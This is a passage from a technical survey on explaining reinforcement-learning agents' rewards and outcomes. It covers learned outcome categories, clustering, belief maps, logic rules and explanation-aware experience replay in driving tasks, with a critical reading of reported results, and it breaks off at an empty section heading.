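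A reward machine can still be useful when individual labels are unreliable. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, which learns the machine from uncertain histories of events. It searches for a set of logical rules that fits as many histories as possible, favouring histories with little uncertainty, and alternates this search with training the agent. Agents trained this way performed about as well as agents with handcrafted reward machines, and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network to remember past events. These results concern the agent's performance, and an engineer who wants to know why the car got −1 on a particular step still depends on the label for that step.

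Sometimes the facts are missing rather than wrong. *Agree to Disagree* (Raymond, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) describes two passengers who both want a priority seat on public transport. They agree that a more serious health condition outweighs age, but neither knows the other's age or health, so neither can verify an argument that compares them on either. The paper's system lets each side raise such an argument as a hypothesis and reveal its own information so that the other side can check the argument.

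A driving explainer would have a similar difficulty if it could not tell whether an ambulance was on an emergency call. A verifier that returns only True or False would have to pick one, so the log would show "school-road limit" or "emergency exemption" when the label should have been "unknown".

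## Finding outcome categories without hand-written rules

Someone who adds a category to a hand-written explainer has to decide that the category exists, write a test for it and name it. Several methods automate one or more of these steps. Most of them explain an agent's actions rather than its rewards, but they face the same difficulty of turning the agent's numbers into the categories people need.

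### Learning to recognise outcomes from a list

The smallest change is to keep the list of categories and replace the written tests with trained classifiers. This is what van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) propose in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, mainly for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. In their example, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding a forest, traps and a monster. Falling into a trap and meeting the monster bring the same large penalty, so the reward alone cannot distinguish them. Two functions translate the agent's data into terms that can:

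$$\mathbf{k}: S \to \mathbf{C} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{t}: \mathbf{C} \times A \to Pr(\mathbf{O})$$

The function $\mathbf{k}$ turns a state into concepts such as "next to a forest". The function $\mathbf{t}$ takes those concepts and an action, and gives the probability of each outcome, such as reaching the goal or falling into a trap. The designers can also mark each outcome as good or bad.

A program can train the classifiers while the agent is still exploring. But a classifier learns to recognise traps from examples that a person or another program has already labelled. In a simulator, those labels would probably come from the code that assigns the penalty, so the classifier saves very little work. It would save more when an outcome is easy to point out but hard to define. For example, people could label video clips in which a car passes too close to a cyclist without first agreeing on a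 distance in centimetres.

The program can then use the translated outcomes to answer questions about alternatives. Suppose a user asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. The program adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user suggested, which gives a second policy that mostly follows the suggestion. It simulates both policies and reports the outcomes that occur under only one of them, such as ending up next to the monster.

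In a pilot survey, 82 people compared example explanations for this grid. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. The survey recorded preferences, so it cannot show whether the explanations improved anyone's understanding.

### Borrowing names from an instructor

People sometimes give an agent instructions while it learns, and a program can reuse the words of those instructions as category names. *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2017) tested this in the game Lunar Lander, where a rocket had to land on a marked spot. The instructions were "fall to the left", "fall straight down" and "fall to the right", coded as −1, 0 and 1.

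The program starts without a mapping from instructions to movements. It keeps only the episodes with the highest total rewards, assuming that an agent that earned more reward was more likely to be following its instructions. It then sorts the changes in the rocket's state over 60 time steps into eight clusters and labels each cluster with the average of the instructions that accompanied those changes. A cluster with equal numbers of "straight down" and "right" would get 0.5 before rescaling, meaning "somewhat to the right", although nobody had given that instruction.

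Nine students watched the first 20 frames of each of 20 landings and predicted where the rocket would come down. Five of them also saw the program's explanations. Their accuracy differed significantly from the others' in only two landings, and in one of those the explanation made the predictions worse. In that landing, the rocket had drifted gently to the left, but most of the clusters described movements to the right, so the program gave values near 0 and the students expected the rocket to fall straight down.

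With 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so neither result is strong evidence. The uneven clusters are still a problem, because they gave the program few ways to describe a drift to the left. The instructions also came from a formula based on the rocket's position, and a human instructor would be less consistent.

### Grouping first and naming later

*CODEX* (Mathes, Inman and colleagues, 2023) starts without instructions or a list of outcomes. Its program describes each step of a game in short sentences, using templates such as "The door is open/closed" and "The player picks up/drops the key". A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm looks for dense groups of similar sentences. The program then uses a typical sentence from each group in a summary for human readers.

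In MiniGrid, a collection of simple games in which the player may have to find a key and unlock a door, one episode produced 145 sentences. The algorithm sorted them into nine clusters, and the final 11-sentence summary included the moments when the player picked up the key, opened the door and reached the goal.

Mathes and colleagues measured the quality of the clusters with the *silhouette coefficient*:

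$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is a sentence's average distance from the others in its cluster, and $b$ is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart. Over 100 MiniGrid episodes, the average value was 0.902 with the chosen language model.

This score is weak evidence that the categories are useful. The program writes "The door is closed" at every step until the door opens, and identical sentences get identical numbers, so some very compact clusters are inevitable. Mathes and colleagues inspected the summaries themselves and did not test them on users.

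The clustering settings also affect which categories appear. In one episode of the strategy game StarCraft II, the program produced 530 sentences. When a cluster needed at least 20 sentences, the algorithm treated those about units forming and leaving groups as noise. When the minimum was 10, they became a cluster. In a driving log with one sentence per crash, a minimum of 20 could cause the algorithm to treat 15 crashes as noise, even though an engineer would probably most want to see them.

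Mathes and colleagues also tried clustering the agent's internal representations of the game, which requires no templates. In the MiniGrid episode above, the 24 steps formed three clusters, divided where the player picked up the key and where the door opened. This method comes closest to discovering categories without domain knowledge, although a person still had to look at the game to interpret the boundaries. In StarCraft II, the same algorithm found no clusters in any episode. Mathes and colleagues suggest that the MiniGrid agent's longer training and simpler environment may explain the difference.

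### Tracing a decision to past experience

Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) cluster whole *trajectories*, the sequences of observations, actions and rewards on which an agent trained. For each cluster, they train a new policy on all the data except that cluster. For example, if a driving policy trained on all the data turns right at a junction but the one trained without cluster 7 turns left, cluster 7 is a candidate explanation for the right turn.

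This requires no names or traffic rules, but a label like "cluster 7" tells a person little until someone watches the trajectories and works out what they have in common. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) notes that such clusters can be hard to interpret. A reproducibility study, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), tested the method in a grid world, three Atari games and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. It found only partial support for three of the original claims, including that trajectories in the same cluster show similar high-level patterns.

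Another difficulty is that one drive can include overtaking, parking and speeding. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides trajectories into shorter segments of behaviour and attributes actions to those segments. An engineer can probably name a segment of overtaking more easily than a cluster of mixed drives, but still has to supply the name.

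All these answers explain decisions. Explaining a result the same way would require retraining the car without a cluster and comparing its returns as well as its turns. The reproducibility study tracks the expected return from the starting state, but that is only a prediction.

### What a Q-value leaves out

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that a trained agent's values do not always reveal which outcomes it was aiming for. Suppose a car at a junction can turn left or right, and both turns lead to a final reward of 2 if it drives well afterwards. The value of the junction is 2 whichever route the car's policy takes, so that value does not show which route it takes. The paper concludes that when several policies are equally good, no explanation constructed after ordinary training is guaranteed to identify the intended outcome.

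The proof is narrower than this conclusion, because its example uses a single value. An observer who also has the policy and a simulator can run the car and see which way it goes, much as van der Waa and colleagues do. But a simulation shows what the trained agent does now. Yau and colleagues want to know which expected events produced its Q-values, and those events can differ from the simulated ones if the training data were unrepresentative or the environment has changed.

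Their solution is to record the missing information during training. Alongside each Q-value, the program keeps a *belief map*, $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$, which estimates how often the agent will later visit each combination of state and action, with later visits weighted less. Whenever Q-learning updates a Q-value, the program also updates the map:

$$\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s_{t+1},a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

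Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, and $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. This is the Q-learning update with this record of the visit in place of the reward.

Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value. For the car that drives slowly past the school, the belief map might contain 2.2 weighted visits to new roads, each worth 1, and 0.2 weighted speeding offences, each worth −1. The Q-value is 2.2 − 0.2 = 2. A different belief map, with 2 weighted visits to new roads and no offences, gives the same Q-value.

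Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained blackjack agent with one trained on a small, fixed replay buffer. The weaker agent stopped drawing cards too early, and its map showed that it overestimated the chance of going bust. A developer could use this to trace the agent's caution back to its training data.

The map is guaranteed to match the Q-values only if the agent stores its Q-values in a table and both the map and the Q-values start at zero. The guarantee does not hold for neural networks, although Yau and colleagues still obtained informative maps with them. The reader must also be able to interpret the states. For blackjack, Yau and colleagues added four final states by hand, for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. These states are outcome categories, and the program learned how often to expect each one but did not discover the categories itself.

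### Following learned rules through training

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from records of what agents did. A person first chooses *predicates*, statements that can be true or false of a state, such as "there is a shelf to the north at distance 1". A program then translates each recorded state into these predicates and looks for the shortest set of rules that connects them to the agent's actions.

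One of their tests used two robots in a simulated warehouse, an 11 × 10 grid with 32 shelves. At any time, two of the shelves were ready for delivery, and the robots earned a reward of 1 for each delivery. Under one learned rule, a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north. Under another, it moves forward if it is carrying a shelf ready for delivery and the other robot is to the east. There is no obvious reason for this second rule.

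To measure how well the rules fit, Veronese and colleagues define an *activation rate* for each action:

$$\text{activation rate} = \frac{\text{times the agent took the action and the rules implied it}}{\text{times the agent took the action}}$$

If a robot loads a shelf 50 times and the rules imply loading in 30 of those cases, the rate is 60%. The rate doesn't count false alarms, so a rule that implied loading in every state would score 100%.

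Over ten training runs, the rate for the full set of rules rose from about 8% to almost 30%. It levelled off before the robots' average return did. Veronese and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy settled before the return. It could also mean that the predicates were too crude to describe later improvements, since even the final rules left most of the robots' actions unexplained.

The breakdown by action is more informative. The rate for loading rose considerably during training, while the rates for moving and turning hardly changed. A robot can reach the same place by different combinations of turns, but only loading picks up a shelf. An engineer looking at the return would see that deliveries had increased, but not which actions had become more regular.

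The return can also stay the same while the policies change. Veronese and colleagues compared the actions that different agents' rules implied in the same situations, and found that the differences kept changing after the training curve had flattened. A result no better than the agent's average would therefore be a poor guide to whether the agent had stopped learning.

Veronese and colleagues also tested the rules in other warehouses. Activation rates generally fell, especially in a larger warehouse, but the rate for loading remained fairly high. These measures are meant for people who develop and check agents. Veronese and colleagues call them "user-independent" because calculating them requires no survey, but the results still depend on the predicates that someone chose.

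### Scoring explanations written as text

An explanation such as "I slow down when the road is narrow" can be convincing but wrong. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes such explanations testable by converting them into rules and using the rules to choose the actions.

A user might ask an agent that controls mobile-phone antennas, "When will you uptilt?" A language model turns the question into a database query for the recorded states in which the agent tilted an antenna upwards. The program converts each measurement in these states into a level such as "low" or "high", clusters the states, and keeps the most frequent combinations of levels in each cluster. Terra and colleagues used a template to turn what those combinations have in common into text, because the language models they tried left out information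 and made mistakes.

When the same combination of levels appears in the explanations of several actions, the rules give priority to the action the agent took most often under that combination. Terra and colleagues compare the actions the rules produce with the agent's recorded actions, and also run the rules in the original environment to measure the reward they earn.

Terra and colleagues tested the method on three standard control tasks and the antenna simulator. An earlier method, Autonomous Policy Explanation, gave no explanation in two of the tasks, because every combination of levels occurred with at least one action. The new method always gave one. Going from two levels per measurement to six raised the average F1 score, a measure of agreement with the agent's actions, from 59.1% to 75.1% across the four environments. It also lengthened the average explanation from about 15 conditions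 to 21, which is a lot to read. They did not test whether people could use the explanations.

Rules that usually match the agent's actions can still perform badly. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the initial two-level rules matched the agent's action about 73% of the time but earned only 17.4% of the highest score. One wrong move at a critical moment can drop the pole. In MountainCar, where a car must build up enough speed to climb a hill, five-level rules matched the agent's action about 92% of the time and completed the task in some episodes.

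In the antenna simulator, the rules that agreed most with the agent did not earn the most reward:

| What controlled the antennas | Agreement with the agent (F1) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original neural network | – | 11.08 |
| New method, two levels | 59.3% | 10.88 |
| Autonomous Policy Explanation | 60.2% | 10.54 |
| New method, six levels, adjusted for agreement | 70.7% | 10.10 |

The differences in reward are small, but they show that the two tests measure different things. An engineer should prefer the six-level rules for understanding the network but might choose the two-level rules to replace it.

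### Where the domain knowledge remains

One way to test whether a method avoids domain knowledge is to move it to a new task and see what needs rewriting. Most of the methods above need some rewriting, unlike the running average.

| Method | What the program learns | What a person still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| van der Waa and colleagues | How to recognise each concept and outcome | The list of concepts and outcomes, and a source of labelled examples |
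| Fukuchi and colleagues | Which movements match which instructions | The instructions, the number of clusters and the time span |
| CODEX | Groups of similar sentences | The sentence templates and the minimum cluster size |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Which training experience affected a decision | An interpretation of each cluster |
| Yau and colleagues | Which future states the agent expects | States that a reader can understand |
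| Veronese and colleagues | Rules that link predicates to actions | The predicates |
| Terra and colleagues | Thresholds, common conditions and rules | Named measurements and the number of levels |

Veronese and colleagues had to write new predicates for each environment. A simulated car at an intersection needed "same lane" and "vehicle crossing", which don't apply in a warehouse. The program could identify which predicates mattered, but it could not add missing ones.

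Terra and colleagues go furthest in automating the definitions because their program can choose the thresholds between "low" and "high" by finding values that separate the agent's actions. However, these thresholds may not match what an engineer means by the words. In the antenna task, part of the reward requires a signal-quality measurement above 13 decibels. In their example, an expert calls only values above 13 "high", but the data separate better at 10. An explanation using the lower threshold would describe a value of 11 as "high" even though it earned no reward for signal quality. This would describe the agent's choices more accurately but could mislead someone who wanted to know why the reward was low.

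The choice of measurements matters even more. If the car's recorded state does not include the distance to cyclists, no choice of thresholds can produce the category "passed too close to a cyclist". Clustering might still group some of the steps where this happened because they share something else, such as a narrow road, but an engineer would probably name the cluster after the road.

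## Training experiments: replaying experience by explanation

Sorting an agent's experience into outcome categories may help it learn, even though the agent has no use for the categories' names. To test this, in 2021 Sovrano and colleagues trained simulated drivers with several kinds of clusters and compared their scores with those of drivers trained without clusters. Their method, *explanation-aware experience replay*, extends an older one, prioritised replay, which they also used as the baseline.

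### Repeating what the agent predicts badly

With *uniform replay*, an agent draws every step in its buffer with equal probability. Prioritised replay favours the steps that the agent currently predicts badly. It measures this with the *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta = R + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s',a) - Q(s,a)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. In the earlier example, the agent estimated the Q-value of driving slowly past the school at 2, and one step gave a new estimate of 2.35, so the error of that step is 0.35. If the error is 0, the agent has nothing to correct, and replaying the step is of little use for now.

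The size of the error serves as the step's priority, and the probability of drawing step $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{|\delta_i|^{\alpha}}{\sum_k |\delta_k|^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the agent favours steps with large errors. At 0, replay is uniform. At 1, a step with an error of 1.6 is 16 times as likely to be replayed as a step with an error of 0.1. At 0.6, the value in the documentation of *XARL*, it is about five times as likely.

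Schaul, Quan and colleagues introduced the method in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015). Their agent did better with it than with uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

Sovrano and colleagues object that the size of an error does not reveal the cause of an event, or whether the event was exceptional. Rare events can also be lost, because an ordinary buffer discards its oldest steps when it is full. If a car commits an ice offence on average once in 20,000 steps, a buffer that holds the last 16,384 steps will contain no ice offence about 44% of the time. The agent then cannot replay one, however large its prediction error was.

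### What the clusters add

Explanation-aware replay puts each new step into a cluster, using the running average, the outcome category or both. To draw a step for training, the program chooses a cluster and then a step within it. A cluster's priority is the sum of the priorities of its steps.

Suppose the buffer contains 11,000 steps of legal driving with an average priority of 0.05, and 273 ice offences with an average priority of 1. The priorities sum to 550 and 273, so the program picks the ice cluster about a third of the time, although it holds only 2.4% of the steps. Once the agent has learned to slow down on ice and the cluster's average priority has dropped to 0.1, the program picks it less than 5% of the time.

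This looks like a large change from ordinary prioritised replay, but it is not one. If $p_i$ is the priority of step $i$ and $c$ is its cluster, the probability of drawing the step is

$$P(c)\,P(i \mid c) = \frac{\sum_{j \in c} p_j}{\sum_k p_k} \cdot \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in c} p_j} = \frac{p_i}{\sum_k p_k}$$

If the choice of cluster and the choice of step within it use the same priorities, the cluster's sum cancels out, and each stored step is exactly as likely to be drawn as it would be without clusters. Sovrano and colleagues do not discuss this, but it suggests that the clusters matter mainly because they change what the buffer keeps.

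A full buffer discards the oldest step from among the clusters that are above a minimum size. With $N$ places in the buffer, $|C|$ clusters and a setting $\xi \geq 1$, the limits on a cluster's size are

$$S_{\min} = \frac{N}{|C|\,\xi} \qquad\qquad S_{\max} = S_{\min} + (\xi - 1)\,|C|\,S_{\min}$$

XARL's documentation shows a buffer of 16,384 steps. With the 20 categories of the hard rule set and $\xi = 3$, each cluster's minimum size is 16,384 / 60, or about 273 steps, and its maximum is about 11,196. The maximum is the space left for one cluster when the other 19 are at their minimum. With $\xi = 1$, the minimum and maximum are equal, and every cluster gets about 819 steps.

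The buffer now keeps every ice offence until there are more than 273 of them. At one offence in 20,000 steps, collecting that many takes about 5.5 million steps, so some of the examples will come from a much less skilled version of the agent. The algorithms in these experiments can learn from such old experience, but some do it better than others. Sovrano and colleagues expected agents that learn better from recent experience to need a higher $\xi$, which leaves more of the buffer for experience from the agent's current behaviour.

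In the documentation, the range instead runs from a minimum of $X$ to $X + \xi X$. For 20 clusters and $\xi = 3$, that would cap a cluster at about 1,092 steps. With $\xi = 1$, one cluster could be up to twice the size of another, whereas the paper's formulas make all clusters the same size.

Prioritised replay also distorts what the agent learns, because the replayed steps are no longer typical of its experience. A car that mostly replays ice offences may come to expect them too often. To correct for this, the program multiplies each update by a weight equal to the probability of the least likely step divided by the probability of the step it drew. If the least likely step has a probability of 0.00001 and the drawn step has 0.0002, the weight is 0.05. Sovrano and colleagues calculate the weight using the joint probability of the cluster and the step. XARL's documentation lists a partial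 correction, which raises the weight to the power of 0.4, giving about 0.30 in this example.

The paper links the three parts of the method to three properties of a good explanation. The clusters provide abstraction, the choice within a cluster provides relevance, and the choice between clusters provides simplicity, because the agent deals with frequent situations before exceptions. The last link is weak, since a common traffic situation isn't necessarily simple.

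They also compare the agent to Luke Skywalker taking flying lessons from Chewbacca, whose growls he learns to connect with his mistakes. Unlike Luke, who hears the growls, the agent's network never receives the labels. The labels only determine which experiences are replayed during training.

### Nine driving tasks

The GridDrive map has 15 × 15 cells. At each step, the agent chooses one of four directions and a speed of up to 12. It observes its vehicle's properties, the neighbouring roads, its position and the cells it has already visited.

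In GraphDrive, the agent also has to control the car. It can turn the wheels up to 45 degrees either way, accelerate by up to 1 m/s² and brake by up to 7 m/s². Speeding, leaving the road or making a U-turn away from a junction gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The dense version rewards the agent in every frame that it drives legally along a new road, in proportion to its speed. The sparse version rewards it only for new junctions. The easy, medium and hard rule sets give three GridDrive tasks and, with the two reward versions, six GraphDrive tasks.

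On GridDrive, Sovrano and colleagues used Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, which estimates a Q-value for each of a limited number of actions. GraphDrive's steering and acceleration can take any value within a range, so they used TD3 and SAC there, which train a second network to choose the action. TD3 explores by adding a fixed kind of random variation to its actions, while SAC learns how much to vary them. They ran each algorithm for 40 million steps with ordinary prioritised replay as the baseline, and again with each kind of cluster.

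| Algorithm | Task | Baseline | How-well labels | Why labels | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Grid Easy | 17.13 | 14.84 | 13.68 | 14.70 |
| DQN | Grid Medium | 7.99 | 7.59 | 8.06 | 11.62 |
| DQN | Grid Hard | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.75 | 3.14 |
| TD3 | Graph Easy | 75.48 | 0.00 | 88.75 | 103.72 |
| TD3 | Graph Medium | 75.48 | 41.31 | 64.80 | 78.34 |
| TD3 | Graph Hard | −0.01 | −0.01 | 20.65 | 14.54 |
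| TD3 | Graph Easy, sparse | 2.65 | −0.04 | 2.61 | 2.55 |
| TD3 | Graph Medium, sparse | 0.34 | −0.04 | 2.54 | 2.75 |
| TD3 | Graph Hard, sparse | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| SAC | Graph Easy | 65.90 | 79.46 | 138.81 | 141.11 |
| SAC | Graph Medium | 65.78 | 76.61 | 112.16 | 111.40 |
| SAC | Graph Hard | 26.85 | 22.92 | 32.14 | 32.58 |
| SAC | Graph Easy, sparse | 3.57 | 3.07 | 4.82 | 4.83 |
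| SAC | Graph Medium, sparse | 2.61 | 2.66 | 2.64 | 2.47 |
| SAC | Graph Hard, sparse | 1.15 | 1.53 | 1.11 | −0.09 |

The scores are median total rewards per episode. Scores from different tasks are not comparable, because the tasks pay differently.

Combined labels beat the baseline in ten of the fifteen comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. SAC's score on Graph Easy more than doubled. On Graph Hard, TD3 learned nothing with ordinary prioritised replay but reached 20.65 with why labels.

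How-well labels, which need no knowledge of the task, did much worse on their own. They beat the baseline in four comparisons, all with SAC, and raised SAC's score on Graph Easy by 21%. With TD3 on the same task, the score fell from 75.48 to 0.

Sovrano and colleagues do not explain the collapse. The experiments differed in both the algorithm and the setting of $\xi$, which was 1 for TD3 and 3 for SAC. In a buffer of 16,384 steps with two clusters, $\xi = 1$ reserves 8,192 places each for "better" and "worse" experience, however common each is. With $\xi = 3$, either cluster can shrink to about 2,731 places. For how-well labels, nobody has reported a test that separates the effect of the algorithm from that of $\xi$.

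Neither kind of label helped on Grid Hard by itself, but using both raised the score from 1.99 to 3.14. This is possibly because a speeding step in GridDrive is never better than average, so adding the comparison mostly splits the legal driving into more clusters. Each new cluster would then get its own share of the buffer, and the agent would keep more examples of success. This would fit Sovrano and colleagues' advice to add positive categories. On the hardest sparse task, however, using both lowered SAC's score from 1.15 to −0.09.

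They also tried the combined labels with every cluster equally likely to be replayed. Unlike the summed priorities, this changes which stored steps the agent replays. It lowered the score in twelve of the fifteen comparisons, and on Grid Hard the score fell to 0.95, less than half the baseline. The agent apparently benefits from having rare cases in the buffer, but not from replaying them as often as common ones.

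### Where the text and the table disagree

The paper's results look more favorable in its text than in its table. According to the text, the clustered agents lose to the baseline only on Grid Easy, and only by 0.4%. In the table, the best of them is about 13% below the baseline there. In the text, combined labels bring gains of 57% on Grid Medium and 81% on Grid Hard, but the gains calculated from the scores are 45% and 58%. The direction of the results is the same, and the gains are still substantial.

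Besides Grid Easy, clustering also lost on the sparse version of Graph Easy, where every clustered TD3 agent scored below the baseline of 2.65. The agent with why labels nearly matched the baseline at 2.61, but the one with how-well labels scored −0.04.

A more serious problem is that the TD3 baseline has the same score, 75.48, and the same quartiles on Graph Easy and Graph Medium. Two rule sets are very unlikely to produce identical results to two decimal places, so one row is probably a copying error. If the medium row is wrong, readers can't tell from the paper whether the labels helped TD3 there.

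According to the text, neither baseline learned a policy on the hardest task, the sparse version of Graph Hard, but SAC achieved positive results with the new method. According to a footnote to the table, however, all agents failed. SAC's baseline scored 1.15, more than SAC scored with why labels, so it makes little sense to count only the clustered agents as successful. The accepted journal manuscript by Sovrano and colleagues from 2022 has the same table and percentages.

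### How much weight the scores can bear

The table reports each agent's best median during training, not its final score, although the caption describes the scores as medians after 40 million steps. Sovrano and colleagues divided each training curve into 20 parts and reported the highest median among them. An agent that drove well for two million steps and then lost that ability would keep its high score.

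Picking the best part also favours agents whose performance fluctuates. If 20 scores vary at random around the same level, the highest will be, on average, nearly two standard deviations above that level. An erratic agent can therefore look better than a steady one that drives just as well overall.

The paper gives a range with each score, such as 136.45 to 145.87 for SAC's 141.11. These are the quartiles within the chosen part of the curve, so they measure how much the score varied during that part of training, not how much it would vary if the agent were trained again. Reinforcement learning results can differ greatly between random starting points, or *seeds*, and Sovrano and colleagues do not state how many seeds they used.

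SAC doubled its score on Graph Easy with why labels and again with combined labels, which is hard to dismiss as noise. But its rise from 2.61 to 2.66 with how-well labels, on the sparse version of Graph Medium, can't be distinguished from noise without repeated runs.

The new method also had one advantage in tuning, because Sovrano and colleagues chose $\xi$ by experiment and the baseline has no such setting. They kept the other settings the same for both methods.

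### Is prioritised replay a strong baseline?

Sovrano and colleagues did not test uniform replay. This matters because later work is less favourable to prioritised replay than the 2015 Atari results, which suggested that it was reliably better than uniform replay.

Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, worked out what the method does in a simpler setting, where a program learns to predict fixed targets. When the program draws examples in proportion to the size of the error $e$ and minimises the squared error, its average update is proportional to

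$$\sum_i |e_i|\, e_i$$

Uniform sampling gives the same average update if the program minimises the cube of the error's size rather than its square. An error of 1 then produces an update 100 times as large as an error of 0.1 does, rather than ten times as large. This speeds up early learning, while the errors are large.

They also identified two weaknesses. The stored priorities become outdated because the program updates a step's priority only when it replays that step. The replayed steps may also cover too little of what the agent can encounter. Guaranteeing each cluster a minimum size might improve coverage, but it could also make the priorities more outdated because it keeps rare steps for longer.

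Panahi, Patterson and colleagues compared prioritised and uniform replay in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024). In one of their tasks, an agent moves left or right along a chain of 50 states, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the right-hand end. At first, the agent can learn only from the step into that last state, so prioritised replay, which would repeat that step often, should have suited the task perfectly.

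Prioritised replay did help when the agent only had to predict the value of each state under random movement and stored the values in a table. When the agent had to find its own way to the end, the advantage disappeared. With a table of Q-values, uniform replay did as well as the original version of prioritised replay and better than two simplified versions. With neural networks, the results overlapped too much to separate the methods, even with 50 seeds.

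Panahi and colleagues then trained DQN on four more tasks, including CartPole and MountainCar. They chose each method's learning rate with 30 seeds and measured its performance with 100 new ones, so that lucky runs would not inflate the results. No prioritised version learned faster than uniform replay on any of the four tasks. They suggest that when a step is replayed too often, the neural network generalises what it learned from that step to states where it does not apply. The safeguards in the original method limit this, but they also make the method behave more like uniform replay.

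These tasks are much smaller than GraphDrive, and the usual result was a tie, so SAC would probably still have shown gains over uniform replay. But prioritised replay may have been no stronger a baseline than the simplest method available. A uniform baseline would have been especially useful on the tasks where TD3's baseline learned nothing.

### Would meaningless clusters do as well?

A higher score shows that sorting the experience helped the agent learn, but not that the labels were true or that reading them would help a person understand the agent better. The sorting might have helped for reasons unrelated to the traffic rules.

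With summed priorities, an agent whose steps were assigned to clusters at random would train almost exactly as in the baseline. Random clusters all fill at about the same rate, so a full buffer would discard roughly its oldest steps, as an ordinary buffer does. The baseline is therefore close to a random-cluster control, and the gains over it are some evidence that the categories matter.

How-well labels are another partial control, because they sort experience by reward alone. Their poor results suggest that separating good rewards from bad ones is not enough. However, they form only two clusters, while the hard rule set has 20 categories, and Sovrano and colleagues did not test whether the number of clusters explains the difference in results.

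A better control would use 20 clusters that ignore the rules but still preserve variety, for instance by sorting GridDrive steps by map position. If these clusters worked as well as the traffic categories, the benefit would come from keeping varied experience; otherwise, more of it would come from the explanation.

### Later buffers sorted by events

*Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022) describes the closest later method, though it doesn't present its categories as explanations. The method divides the buffer into a default table for all experience and a separate table for each type of event. The designer writes a condition for each event, much like the condition for an outcome category. When a step meets the condition, the program copies it and a set number of the steps before it into the event's table. Training draws a fixed share of its steps from each table.

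Keeping the earlier steps helps when the decisive mistake, such as the turn off the motorway, was legal. An event table for speeding that includes the previous 20 steps could store the turn along with the offence. The agent would then train on the turn, although the table doesn't identify which of the 20 steps was the cause. The paper also includes a mathematical analysis of how the oversampling affects the speed of learning.

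*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) uses this idea to train game-playing agents that can adopt different styles of play. In one game, the buffer has a table for each kind of scenario. In another, the program stores experience when an event typical of a style occurs, such as damage caused by playing in that style. Drawing evenly from the tables prevents the most common situations from dominating training. The paper credits earlier work on multi-tables and event tables for this design.

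### Training agents to predict explanations

Clusters affect an agent only through the experience it replays. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) instead trained the agent's network to predict the explanations themselves, written as sentences.

Their agents moved around a room with four objects and had to pick the odd one out. One object might be the only green one, for example, but share its shape and texture with other objects. The agent had to compare all four, because an object that looks unique beside two others may match the fourth.

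The environment produced two types of sentence during training. *Property explanations* described the relevant features of the object in front of the agent. *Reward explanations* came after the agent had chosen, and named the features that made the choice right or wrong. They give the reason for a reward in much the same way as outcome categories do.

Agents trained with both types of explanation solved the task more than 90% of the time, in a flat version of the room and in a three-dimensional one. Agents trained without explanations learned part of the task in the flat room and stayed near chance in the three-dimensional one. Lampinen and colleagues trained five agents per condition in the flat room and three in the three-dimensional one. They tested all agents without explanations, so the agents trained with explanations had learned something about the task and were not just following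 instructions.

Another experiment gave the agent a magic wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture. In each episode, only one of these properties determined the reward, and the agent had three trials to discover which one before a final trial worth ten times as much. Agents learned to run these experiments only if they had explanations. Those given only property explanations or only reward explanations learned nothing on the difficult episodes unless they had the reward type.

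Lampinen and colleagues included a kind of control that the driving experiments lacked. They trained some agents to predict sentences drawn at random from all possible rooms, which did not help. Sentences about the right room that ignored the agent's behaviour helped less than sentences about what it had just done. So giving the network something extra to predict was not enough. Giving the agent the sentences as input did not help either, perhaps because a network can easily ignore an input but has to learn something to predict a target.

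These controls show that the content of an explanation can matter to an agent, but another experiment shows why an explanation that helps isn't necessarily true. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so any of the three could have been the reason for the reward. Some agents received explanations that mentioned only colour, others only shape or only texture. In the test, each property indicated a different object, and more than 85% of the time agents chose the object indicated by the property they had learned to explain.

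The rewards were equally consistent with all three explanations, and each group of agents learned a different rule because it was given a different explanation. This effect is useful to a designer who wants an agent to attend to one property. But no test of what the agents learned could show that colour, rather than shape, was the real reason for a reward, so an engineer cannot find out why a reward occurred by checking which explanation trains the agent best.

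### Handing over key decisions

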